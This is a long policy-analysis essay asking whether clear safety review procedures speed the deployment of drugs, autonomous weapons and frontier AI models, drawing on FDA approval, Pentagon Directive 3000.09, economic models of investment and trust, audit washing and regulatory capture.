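# When safety review speeds deployment: clear approval procedures for weapons, drugs and frontier AI

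## What a safety review is and what it should be compared with

In January 2023 the US Department of Defense reissued its policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The new policy was 24 pages long, up from 15. Experts in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* thought the longer policy would encourage such weapons, because program managers could now see what they had to do to get one approved.

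Some officials and scholars argue that developers, funders and users hold back when they cannot tell what the authorities will require, and that a safety review with known steps lets them go ahead. Most people expect more review to mean fewer and later products, because a review takes time and money and sometimes ends in a refusal. The argument has been made about drugs, weapons and frontier models, which are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Whether a review procedure speeds deployment is a separate question from whether faster deployment leaves people safer.

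A *safety review* is a required or optional examination of a product's risks before anyone uses it. Some reviews only inform the developer, who then decides what to do. An *approval* is a review whose outcome decides whether people may use the product. *Deployment* is when someone fields, sells or releases the product, and *adoption* is its later spread among users.

Approval governs when a product can be deployed, but has less control over how it is adopted afterwards. Once US regulators have approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for others. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, cite an estimate that about half of all use of anticancer chemotherapy drugs is for purposes that the approved label does not list.

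### The ordinary route to deployment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug in the United States, and its control starts before the drug is tested on people. The developer must first file an application that includes animal data on harmful effects. Trials then proceed in phases. Phase 3, the last before approval, yields most of the safety data, and the FDA estimates that roughly 25 to 30% of drugs get past it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that a company usually needs at least two well-controlled phase 3 studies, with several hundred to 3,000 patients.

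The company then submits everything it has in a New Drug Application. The FDA's *Step 4*, a public guide to this stage, describes the review. A team checks that the application is complete and can refuse to take it up if it is not. If it is complete, the team has 6 to 10 months to review it. A medical officer and a statistician go through the clinical data, a pharmacologist goes through the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results. A senior official makes the decision, and the drug stays off the market until then. Waiting is therefore the drug's *default outcome*, meaning what happens if the reviewer does nothing. The other possible default is that a product goes ahead.

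Weapons follow a different path, because the Pentagon is both the reviewer and the customer. A weapon begins in a science and technology phase of laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. It enters formal development at a decision point called Milestone B, goes through testing, and reaches deployment when the military fields it. The reissued policy, Directive 3000.09, also requires a *senior review* of some autonomous weapons, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for urgent military need. Under the directive, DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), weapons exempt from the senior review must still go through testing and meet the ordinary purchasing rules.

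An AI company usually decides for itself whether to release a model. Its staff, sometimes with outside testers, run *evaluations*, tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. Managers weigh the results, add safeguards such as filters that block certain requests, and choose a form of release. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, it can change or withdraw the model later. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Unless an outside reviewer steps in, the model is released as soon as the company is ready, whereas a drug stays off the market until a regulator approves it.

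### Stringency, clarity, predictability and speed

People who complain that a review is burdensome may have any of four properties in mind. *Stringency* is how much evidence of safety the review requires. *Clarity* is how well a developer can know in advance what the review requires and who decides. *Predictability* is how well a developer can foresee the review's length and outcome. *Speed* is how long the review takes.

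The Pentagon's original 2012 directive on autonomous weapons was strict but unclear. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the senior review as "incredibly rigorous". But Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told Breaking Defense that officials could not necessarily tell whom to talk to or how to start a review.

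A recent FDA program was fast but not very clear. The agency announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher in June 2025 and aimed to cut reviews from 10 to 12 months to 1 or 2 months for drugs that served at least one of five national priorities, including affordability and domestic supply. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that drugs with a voucher had to meet the same legal standard as any other drug, so on paper the reviews were as strict as before. The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months ahead of the usual schedule.

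The voucher program drew scrutiny over possible favoritism toward firms that had met President Trump's demands, for instance on prices. *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) found that experts consistently questioned how the agency chose the winners. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the program and that applications to it no longer advanced, though the FDA's parent department insists that the pilot is continuing. A company that had planned its launch around a two-month review could no longer count on one.

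A review's requirements can also stay clear while its timing becomes less predictable. Statute and published guidance set out what the FDA expects, but a developer who knows them well may still misjudge the wait if the agency is short of staff. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency is still rebuilding after layoffs and early retirements the year before, and that drug developers find it harder to deal with.

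Clear and predictable rules help a product reach the market only when the developer can meet them. India's ban on e-cigarettes gave every seller a clear answer at once, but the answer was that they could not sell the product. In *Closing the gap* (2022), the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that advises the British government, lists the ban among rules that impede innovation.

### Three baselines

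A claim that a review speeds deployment compares the review with some alternative, which economists call a baseline. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024), define the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the proposed regulation, and warn that the choice of baseline can have "a profound influence" on the results. Because the baseline is a projected future, describing present conditions is not enough. People arguing about safety review use three different baselines, often without naming them.

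A safety review can be compared with no review, where the product goes through only its ordinary process. For an autonomous weapon, that process still includes testing and acquisition rules, since the directive makes the senior approvals "supplementary" to other requirements. Compared with that process, two extra rounds of approval add work before fielding, even if the instructions are clear.

A safety review can also be compared with a vaguer version of the same review, which is roughly what the 2012 directive offered. The Regulatory Horizons Council gives a civilian parallel in the European Union, which never banned genetically modified organisms, but whose regulatory process and the uncertainty around it led companies such as BASF to abandon products already in development. The council also blames unsettled rules for the slow growth of drone delivery. It offers both cases as short illustrations,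 without measuring the effect of the rules, and BASF may also have doubted that Europeans would buy modified food. The council discusses mobile phone services that waited years for radio spectrum too, but concedes that the effect of the delay is hard to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

The last baseline is a ban, or the belief that one exists. CSIS has had to explain that the Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Defense Department policy. An official who thinks the department forbids such weapons will not propose one. Compared with that supposed ban, any review that a weapon can pass is an improvement, and so is a press briefing that corrects the mistake.

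An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose ten projects would each be ready for use after 12 months. A clear review takes six months and turns one project down. A vague review takes 18 months and also turns one down, and four sponsors never apply because they cannot work out how.

| Situation | Projects deployed | Month of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 12 |
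| Clear review | 9 | 18 |
| Vague review | 5 | 30 |
| Ban, or belief in a ban | 0 | never |

Under the clear review, one fewer project is deployed than with no review, and deployment takes six months longer. Compared with the vague review, four more projects are deployed, a year sooner, and compared with the ban, nine more are deployed. So "review speeds deployment" is false if the alternative is no review, and true if it is the vague review or the ban. These figures ignore the possibility that buyers may avoid a product nobody has checked, in which case even the comparison with no review could favor the clear review. The table also doesn't show whether anyone is safer, which depends on whether the rejected project was the dangerous one and on what the four extra projects do once they are in use.

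The choice of baseline can decide the answer, so an advocate has a reason to pick a convenient one. Dale Whittington, commenting on draft US government guidance for regulatory analysis, argues that analysts should routinely use several baselines, which exposes their assumptions and leaves less room for strategic choice. Once a regulation has taken effect, researchers can look for real comparisons. The EPA suggests using similar facilities not covered by the regulation, and data from several years before and after it took effect.

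Weapons exempt from the senior review come close to the no-review baseline, and the years before the 2023 revision can serve as the vague-review baseline. Both comparisons are imperfect. Many of the exempt weapons are defensive systems supervised by an operator, which are quite unlike the weapons that need approval, and much else in military technology changed over the same years.

### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

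A reviewer can approve something that does harm, or can refuse or delay something that would have helped. If the reviewer wrongly approves a weapon, it may fire when it should not, as Patriot missile launchers did in 2003, and if the reviewer wrongly delays one, a defense may be missing when an attack comes. Approving an AI model might give a hacker a useful tool, while refusing it might keep the same tool from the people who repair software.

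Statistical labels don't help much here. Viscusi and Zeckhauser call approving an unsafe drug a type II error, while *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, calls it a type 1 error.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser express the trade-off as a formula. Without the drug, a patient survives with probability *s*. The drug adds *i* to that probability through its benefits and subtracts *r* through its side effects. If a death caused by the drug counts *w* times as heavily as a death it would have prevented, the value of taking it is *s* + *i* − *wr*, and taking it makes sense when *i* is larger than *wr*. Among 1,000 patients, a drug that saves 15% and kills 10% saves 150 people and kills 100, so 50 more people live. A reviewer who sets *w* at 1.5 is indifferent, because 1.5 times 10% is 15%. With *w* at 2, the reviewer refuses the drug, and 50 more patients die than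 if it had been approved.

The two scholars favor a *w* of 1, which maximizes the chance of survival. They argue that the FDA in practice gives far more weight to the deaths it might cause, partly to avoid blame. Their model leaves out cost and every outcome short of death, so it cannot be used to set the approval threshold for a painkiller.

Regulators are more likely to be blamed for harm that people can see. According to the critics' essay, if a new drug makes a child gravely ill, reporters can film the child in the hospital and Congress can summon the officials who approved it. But if a child dies for want of a drug still under review, the parents and even the doctor may never learn that the drug existed. People with AIDS were a rare exception because they were organized and vocal.

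The essay also quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. Miller's team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but would not sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller describes the same motive that Viscusi and Zeckhauser identify, but this is one story from an official who became a critic, and it cannot show how common such refusals were.

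Mistaken approvals also leave records that anyone can count. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that of 548 new drugs the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999, 45 later acquired a *boxed warning*, the strongest safety warning on a US label, and 16 left the market. No register lists the patients who died waiting for a drug to be approved, so the nearest substitute is to compare countries. At least 29 countries had approved the cancer drug oxaliplatin before the United States did in 2002, which suggests that some American patients went without it for no good reason. But other countries also approved thalidomide, a sedative and morning-sickness drug that proved unsafe, while the United States held it back.

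## The case that clear review brings faster and safer adoption

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the autonomous weapons directive. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that mistaken beliefs about the policy have created "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to weapons that the policy allows. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly writes in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that the old directive's lack of clarity "cast a shadow over the development of emerging technologies".

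Horowitz and Kahn mostly compare a clear review with a vague one, or with an imagined ban. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, and two co-authors go further, arguing that people may use a product more when it requires approval than when it faces no review at all.

The full argument depends on several steps, each of which can fail. When a review's requirements are public, developers design to them, officials stop rejecting projects they wrongly think are forbidden, and funders can tell how long their money must last. When a product passes, users trust it more, and the people who chose to deploy it can defend their decision if it fails.

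### Developers design to a known standard

Horowitz describes the Pentagon's senior review as "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist". A developer who has the checklist on the first day can plan the right trials and drop features that would fail.

Publishing clear approval criteria can make a project worth starting even if the standard stays the same. Suppose a project costs 40 to develop and pays 100 if reviewers approve it, and nothing if they refuse. Under vague criteria, the developer has to guess what the reviewers want and has a 0.35 probability of approval. The expected payoff is 35, which is 5 less than the cost, so the project is not worth starting. If the reviewers publish the same standard, the developer can design to it, and the probability of approval rises to 0.6. The expected payoff is then 60, which is 20 more than the cost. The project would still be worth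 starting if meeting the standard added 15 to the cost.

The result depends on what the developer believed beforehand. Another developer might put the chance of passing at 0.5 under the vague criteria and go ahead, expecting to gain 10. If the developer learns from the published standard that the real chance is 0.2, it expects to lose 20 and drops the project. That saves money, and perhaps prevents harm, but one fewer product reaches the reviewers. Clear criteria bring more projects forward only if developers had been too pessimistic, or if they can improve their designs once they know the standard.

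A developer may also learn to pass the test without making the product any safer. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2004) compares this problem in schools to policing speeding drivers. He argues that if there are few police, it is better to tell drivers where the police are, because drivers will at least slow down there. If there are plenty of police, or the fines are high, secrecy makes drivers obey the law everywhere. Similarly, Lazear would tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what is on the exam, and keep the exam vaguer for pupils who learn easily.

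If the analogy holds for safety review, published criteria help most with developers who would otherwise test very little, but may do harm with capable developers who would have tested widely if they had to guess the criteria. A reviewer can reduce this harm by publishing the standard and keeping the test cases secret.

### Officials stop enforcing a ban that does not exist

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for countering drones, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". He was wrong, and CSIS pointed out that the directive did not even require senior review for the kind of defense he was working on. Kahn reports that some leaders in the department saw the extra review as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" against autonomous systems. An official who thinks this way can stop a project before any reviewer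 sees it, leaving no formal refusal to appeal.

A misreading of policy is hard to tell from a preference, though. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a human had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against a person. He said this was where "I draw the line" and that he thought it was well within current policy. If he meant that policy required it, he was wrong, but he might have kept the same view after being corrected.

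A shortage of proposals between 2012 and the revision could also reflect immature technology as well as fear of a ban. Horowitz himself writes that some of what was science fiction in 2012 had only become technically possible by the time of the revision. The clearer text did not end the confusion either. More than two years after the revision, Horowitz found the same myths still circulating and urged the department to explain its policy better.

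### Funders can plan

The Regulatory Horizons Council writes that regulation that deals with public concerns in a "proportionate, clear, and predictable way" can be important for investment. It also suggests that regulators consult a standing panel of investors. In a foreword to the council's report, Anita Frew, chair of Rolls-Royce, says regulation can give markets the confidence to invest in products at an early stage.

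An investor may be unsure whether a product will pass review or when it will pass. A low chance of passing discourages investment, as in the example above. An uncertain date has the opposite effect in the arithmetic, making investment more attractive, though this may seem counterintuitive.

If a firm discounts future money at a continuous rate of 10% a year, a payoff *t* years away is worth e^(−0.1*t*) of its full value. A review that takes exactly two years leaves the firm with 0.819 of the value. If the review is equally likely to take six months or three and a half years, the average wait is still two years, but the firm keeps 0.951 of the value in the quick case and 0.705 in the slow one, for a slightly higher average of 0.828. The average is higher because discounting takes less from each further year of delay, so approval 18 months early adds 0.132, while approval 18 months late subtracts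 only 0.114. Uncertain timing alone therefore doesn't deter a firm that cares only about the average result. It deters a firm only if the firm is short of money, dislikes risk, or has something to gain by waiting until the rules become clearer.

A shortage of money makes the biggest difference. Suppose the firm can survive for three years without sales. It will survive a two-year review, but under the uncertain review it has an even chance of going bankrupt before approval. The uncertain review is then worth half of 0.951, or 0.476, compared with 0.819 for the two-year review. A project that costs 40 and passes with probability 0.6 would gain about 9 on average under the two-year review and lose about 11 under the uncertain one.

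In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), the economist Parker Rogers builds a similar effect into a model of medical device regulation. Rogers assumes that delay forces firms to raise more outside money, which is hardest for small and inexperienced ones. Rogers cites a survey of mostly young device firms that put the average burden of the FDA's lighter review at $24 million and a ten-month delay. A large company with cash reserves can wait out a slow review, so predictable timing should matter most to its smaller rivals.

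Dislike of risk gives the argument only limited support. In the standard economic model, people who would turn down a fair bet on the size of a prize should still prefer an uncertain date when the prize is fixed. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, ran an experiment with real incentives and found that almost all subjects violated this prediction. But a firm's owners may think differently from experimental subjects, and their dislike of risk has to be fairly strong to support the argument. A developer who judges the discounted payoff by its logarithm, a common way to model caution, is exactly indifferent between the two reviews, so only a more cautious developer would pay for a fixed date.

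*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, a 1990 working paper, explains that firms can seldom get their money back from an investment but can often delay it until they know more. Suppose a project costs 40 and pays 100 if it passes review. In a year the agency will clarify its rules, and the project's chance of passing will then turn out to be either 0.7 or 0.2, which are equally likely. If the firm invests now, the chance is 0.45 and the expected gain is 5. If it waits, it will invest only if the chance is 0.7, when the expected gain is 30. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of 15, which is worth 13.6 today at a 10% discount rate. The firm does better to wait, even though the project is already worth starting.

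The economist Nancy Stokey models this behavior in *Wait-and-See* (2013), where a firm expects a tax change but does not know the new rate. The firm stores up projects and cash, then invests in a burst once it learns the rate. This result assumes that no rival can take the firm's projects. If one could, both would rush to invest first. Uncertain rules should therefore hold back a defense contractor with a protected design more than a company in a close race to market. The model also implies that an agency can cause a pause by announcing that it will clarify its rules soon.

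### Users trust what has passed

Buyers may avoid a good product because they cannot tell it from a bad one. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how this can destroy a market, using the example of used cars, where bad ones are called "lemons". Ariel Katz, a law professor at the University of Toronto, applies the idea to medicines.

Suppose half the drugs on sale work and are worth 100 to a patient, the other half are worthless, and patients cannot tell which are which. They will pay no more than the average value, 50. If a working drug costs 60 to develop and make, its maker loses money and leaves the market. Patients realize that only worthless drugs remain, and the price falls to zero. Now suppose a reviewer whom everyone trusts tests each drug, at a cost to the maker of 20. An approved drug sells for 100 and costs 80, so making working drugs is profitable again.

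Drugs fit this account well because patients often cannot judge a medicine even after taking it. They might have recovered anyway, and separating the drug's effect from luck takes a trial with many patients. Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, recalls the Carbolic Smoke Ball, a British device whose maker offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using it. A Mrs. Carlill used it as instructed, caught influenza and had to sue for the money. The few firms whose medicines worked could not easily distinguish themselves from sellers like that. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a conference abstract, similarly argues that cheap, poor trials drive out good ones unless a referee sets quality standards in advance.

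Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff's *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009) turns the idea into a mathematical model. A firm can test its product in public before applying for approval, and the regulator has a higher standard than the firm. Suppose public knowledge about the product is equivalent to 4 successes in 10 trials, for an estimated quality of 0.40, and the regulator requires 0.41. With no regulator, the firm would sell at once and save the cost of more tests. If the regulator can refuse, the firm has to run another trial. A success raises the estimate to 5 in 11, about 0.45, and a failure lowers it to 4 in 11, about 0.36. Either result leaves users less uncertain, although neither the firm nor the regulator set out to inform them.

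In the model, users then try one product at a time and switch when another looks better. Since they know more about regulated products, they switch to good ones sooner. They may even choose a regulated product over an unregulated one that looks slightly better at first. According to Carpenter and colleagues, this happens even if approval brings "little or no improvement in safety or quality".

That result depends on how much a user loses by trying a product and giving it up. In the usual theory of trial and error, uncertainty can make an untried product more attractive, because the user can keep it if it is good and drop it if it is bad. Carpenter and colleagues instead assume a penalty for abandoning a product. That assumption is reasonable for a drug that might do permanent damage, but much less so for software that a customer can delete.

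Medical devices provide some evidence. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared the European Union with the United States, which requires more testing before sale, and found patterns that suggest users learn something valuable from the extra tests. They estimated that American policy was close to optimal, given the cost and delay of testing, and that Europe would benefit from more testing. In an earlier version, they put Europe's possible gain at 20% and concluded that without information from testing, risk would "severely inhibit usage". That last conclusion is a projection from their model, since they did not observe a market without testing.

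Approval helps sales only if it raises what buyers will pay by more than it costs the maker. If the review in the drug example cost 50 instead of 20, a working drug would cost 110 but sell for 100, so no company would bring it to market. The economist Sam Peltzman, an influential critic of drug regulation, argued in a 1973 footnote that if certification were worth its cost, the number of new drugs should have risen after Congress tightened the rules in 1962, but it fell. Katz replies that the number recovered in the 1980s and 1990s, but grants that science and the law had also changed.

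Users must also trust the reviewer. Carpenter and colleagues concede that much of the benefit disappears if people think a firm has fooled the regulator or is colluding with it. In a 2000 Pew survey, more than 80% of Americans viewed the FDA favorably, over twice the figure for the government as a whole, though Katz notes that trust in the agency later declined. Katz adds that sales depend more on what people believe about the regulator than on how well it does its job. A poor review that people trusted would also raise demand, but would leave them less safe.

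Even an honest regulator makes mistakes that users cannot see, so users who treat every approval alike will trust some products too much. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* models a regulator who knows less than the firm. When the testing period is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms, which can test more cheaply, and to reject good ones from small firms, but the pattern reverses when the period is long.

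Katz also observes that buyers have more confidence in an approval if they know the regulator is overcautious. But that confidence comes from the regulator's strictness, so a reviewer who publishes an easy standard gives users little reason to trust what passes.

Horowitz writes that by putting weapons through review, the department can "increase trust and confidence among warfighters" and make the weapons more effective in use. He offers no survey or trial to support this. Soldiers do not choose among products as doctors and patients do, so their trust would affect whether they rely on the weapon they have. For review to build that trust, they also have to learn what the tests found. Carpenter and colleagues assume that users know the results, but admit that even published medical trials often fail to influence the people choosing a treatment.

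### Decision-makers gain cover

People who decide whether to field a risky product worry about blame. A program manager will not carry all the blame for a failed weapon if the Pentagon's top officials signed off on it. Horowitz comes close to this point when he says the directive reminds leaders to take "an extra look" at weapons that might "raise eyebrows".

FDA review has protected makers of medical devices from some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of device approval blocks many injury claims under state law. In the 1990s, makers of many devices that had gone through the lighter FDA review also had substantial protection.

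This protection may have made firms less careful. When the FDA released some device types from the lighter review, their makers lost the legal defense, and Rogers found that serious adverse events then fell. The drop was mostly among larger firms, which cannot easily escape a big damages award through bankruptcy. When the FDA released another group of devices whose makers had already lost the defense, Rogers detected no change in safety. These were established products with well-understood faults, and Rogers warns that lifting review from newer ones can raise the risk.

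A review that protects the developer from blame can also leave the reviewer open to it. Like the FDA supervisor in the human insulin case, a reviewer who fears blame may hold a product back, for instance by asking for more evidence. A published standard should help, because the reviewer can point out that the product met it.

### Why supporters expect more safety as well

Horowitz wants the Pentagon to adopt autonomy with "responsible speed", and does not think safety has to suffer. He thinks the directive mostly spells out criteria that "weapons developers should already be meeting". Developers who know from the start what evidence reviewers want can gather it while the design is still easy to change, rather than having to repeat trials or ask reviewers to accept less evidence after most of the money is spent. The 2023 revision created a working group to help projects through the process,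 and Kahn expects it to give senior advisers the evidence they need to judge whether a weapon is safe.

Supporters can also argue that developers will stop avoiding review once it is clear. If a review is opaque, a developer has reason to redesign a weapon until it fits an exemption, or to present a new function as a routine update. Neither Horowitz nor Kahn documents a case of this. Kahn does welcome a change that makes the second tactic harder. An existing weapon that gains autonomous functions may now need senior review, even after years in service. But that change widens the rule and does not depend on developers becoming more willing to come forward.

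Early planning also works best against failures someone has foreseen. Carpenter and colleagues leave sudden disasters out of their model, though they say that adding them would be of "vital importance". They call such disasters the "exploding toaster" problem, after an example the law professor Elizabeth Warren used in proposing safety review for financial products. The users in their model discover a product's faults gradually and can switch to another in time, but a patient or a soldier may not be able to.

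## The case that clear review makes risky technology easier to approve

Some critics of the Pentagon's weapons directive object to it because they agree with its supporters that a clear procedure speeds deployment. Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision "facilitates US development of autonomous weapons systems" if developers follow existing rules, and that it is "not a policy of self-restraint."

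Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that co-founded the campaign, reviewed the revision with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The two groups wrote that the revision's more specific procedures "may also help accelerate" the development of autonomous weapons. The clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that the directive could do this "instead of creating adequate controls". Their source for the prediction is an email from Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, who was also one of the experts in the Breaking Defense article. The critics and supporters disagree mainly about safety. On speed, the critics have no more data than the supporters, and both rely on experts' reading of the text.

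### A pass can earn more trust than the tests justify

Supporters of clear review want users to trust a product that has passed, but critics fear that people will trust it for more than the review established. Under the 2012 directive, testing was supposed to "ensure" that a weapon was robust enough to keep failures to a minimum. Under the 2023 version, testing "will provide sufficient confidence" of this, and the phrase "sufficient confidence" appears six times. Human Rights Watch takes the new wording to imply that a weapon is robust once the developer has run the tests. The new wording may just be more accurate, since no test can ensure that a weapon will not fail, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

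Researchers use the term "audit washing" for an audit that makes an inadequate system look sound. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that analyzes DNA evidence, argues that a badly designed standard can contribute to this because auditors can follow it and still miss what its creators wanted them to find. A compliant audit may also change little. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of AI hiring tools, but according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), it imposes no duty on anyone when an audit finds a disparity. An employer could get a bad result and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

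Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, see a similar danger in military AI. In safety engineering, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment, and regulators often base approvals on it. The threshold for "safe enough" can be a number. For instance, the strictest of four standard safety levels allows a system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now use "safety case" for claims without such a threshold, for example that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". Officials who know the term from other equipment may then approve systems that have "only a veneer of safety".

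Politicians may have their own reasons to accept a weak test. *Auditing of AI* (2024) observes that investors demand financial audits because their money is at risk, whereas policymakers press for AI audits partly to maintain their political legitimacy. An official with that motive needs an audit to take place, regardless of what it finds.

Defenders can answer that reviewers should publish what they tested and how sure they are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent audits of AI companies, with stated levels of assurance, access to non-public information, and checks that continue as the systems change. These details would help anyone who reads them, but approval is a yes-or-no decision, and a customer who knows only that a system was approved cannot tell how strong the evidence was.

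### A checklist may add confidence without adding safety

In War on the Rocks, Horowitz reassures developers that the Pentagon's evaluation process for autonomous weapons "maps onto the rigorous requirements" the department already has. Critics could respond that if developers already had to meet the criteria, listing them in one place makes approval easier without making any weapon safer.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a product can comply with safety regulations and still be dangerous. The airliner entered service in 2017, and two crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Boeing had made faulty assumptions about software that pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions, and many pilots did not know the software existed. Yet Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had both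 concluded that the plane complied with the regulations. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*.

The 737 MAX case is weaker evidence against checklists than DeFazio's remark suggests. The House committee found that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020), and reviewers cannot apply criteria to facts they never see. A single failure also doesn't show how many faults the same rules caught in other aircraft.

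A weak standard can make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies, one that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for one use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety.

Suppose each unit of safety brings in 2 units of revenue, the firms split the revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each firm adds 0.5, so the product has a safety of 1 and each firm earns 0.75. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the builder, to deliver a safety of at least 0.9. The builder can add nothing, because the specialist will have to do all the work, and the builder's profit rises to 0.9. The specialist's profit falls to 0.09, which is still better than giving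 up. The product's safety is then 0.9, lower than with no regulation.

Under a stricter rule in the same model, the builder must reach 0.6 and the specialist 1.2. The product is then safer than it was without regulation, and each firm earns 0.84 instead of 0.75. Neither firm would have gone that far alone, because each pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half the revenue. The difference between the weak and strict standards comes from how much the regulator demands and of whom, not from clarity, since both firms know the rule in advance in either case. The result assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product.

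Defenders of the Pentagon's checklist can add that old rules protect people only if developers follow them. Wood and Hamilton (*Winning by the Rules*, 2026) warn that many rules that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some deadly. The directive also goes beyond the old rules in places. Human Rights Watch welcomes its requirement that designers limit where a weapon can operate as well as for how long.

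Wood and Hamilton raise a harder problem for any checklist. Armed forces have good reason to retrain a weapon's software on fresh battlefield data, and even a small change in the data can alter the weapon's behavior in ways that are hard to understand. Testing may take longer than producing the next version, so by the time a weapon passes, the developer may want to field different software.

### Objectors may have to prove harm

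Human Rights Watch wants governments to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and autonomous weapons that target people. Under such a ban, an objector would only have to show that a weapon belonged to a banned class. The Pentagon's directive does not ban any class of weapon, so an objector has to argue that a particular weapon is too likely to fail, usually without seeing the test results. When advocacy groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been through the review, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems.

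*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found a similar pattern in employment law. Employers had responded to civil rights laws by setting up grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. In a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999, judges increasingly treated the mere existence of such measures as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the people suing had little power, and when the case depended on features of the organization that nobody could observe directly.

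Both conditions could apply to safety review. Civilians in a foreign war have little influence in Washington, and outsiders cannot see how a weapon's software chooses a target. But Edelman's team measured how judges reasoned, not how much discrimination took place, so employers with grievance procedures may have treated their workers better than those without them. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's later book, asks when such symbolic measures might be effective.

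Review puts the burden of proof on objectors if the alternative is a ban, because it gives developers a way to go ahead. It puts the burden on developers if they could otherwise go ahead without review. A drug company has to show the FDA that its drug works and is acceptably safe, whereas anyone who objects to an AI company's own decision to release a model has to find the evidence themselves.

Edelman's work also gives supporters of clarity an argument. According to *Let's Talk* (2019), she blames symbolic compliance partly on ambiguous law and a lack of clear outcome measures. A clear rule about results, such as a maximum rate of attacks on the wrong target in trials, would address both problems, while a clear rule about steps, such as a requirement to file a test plan, would still leave outcomes without a clear measure.

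### Reviewers may come to favor approval

In *regulatory capture*, special interests influence what the state does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, as in AI. Large companies often promote standards that match their own internal practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources or different systems will struggle to comply. Such a standard can be clear and still favor the company that proposed it, because that company already complies.

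Reviewers who depend on the firms they review have a reason to go easy on them. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, Boeing employees did some of the 737 MAX's certification work for the FAA, and the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's review of their products.

The best evidence that it matters who pays the reviewer comes from a field experiment with industrial plants in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied a system in which each plant hired and paid its own pollution auditor. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was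 59%.

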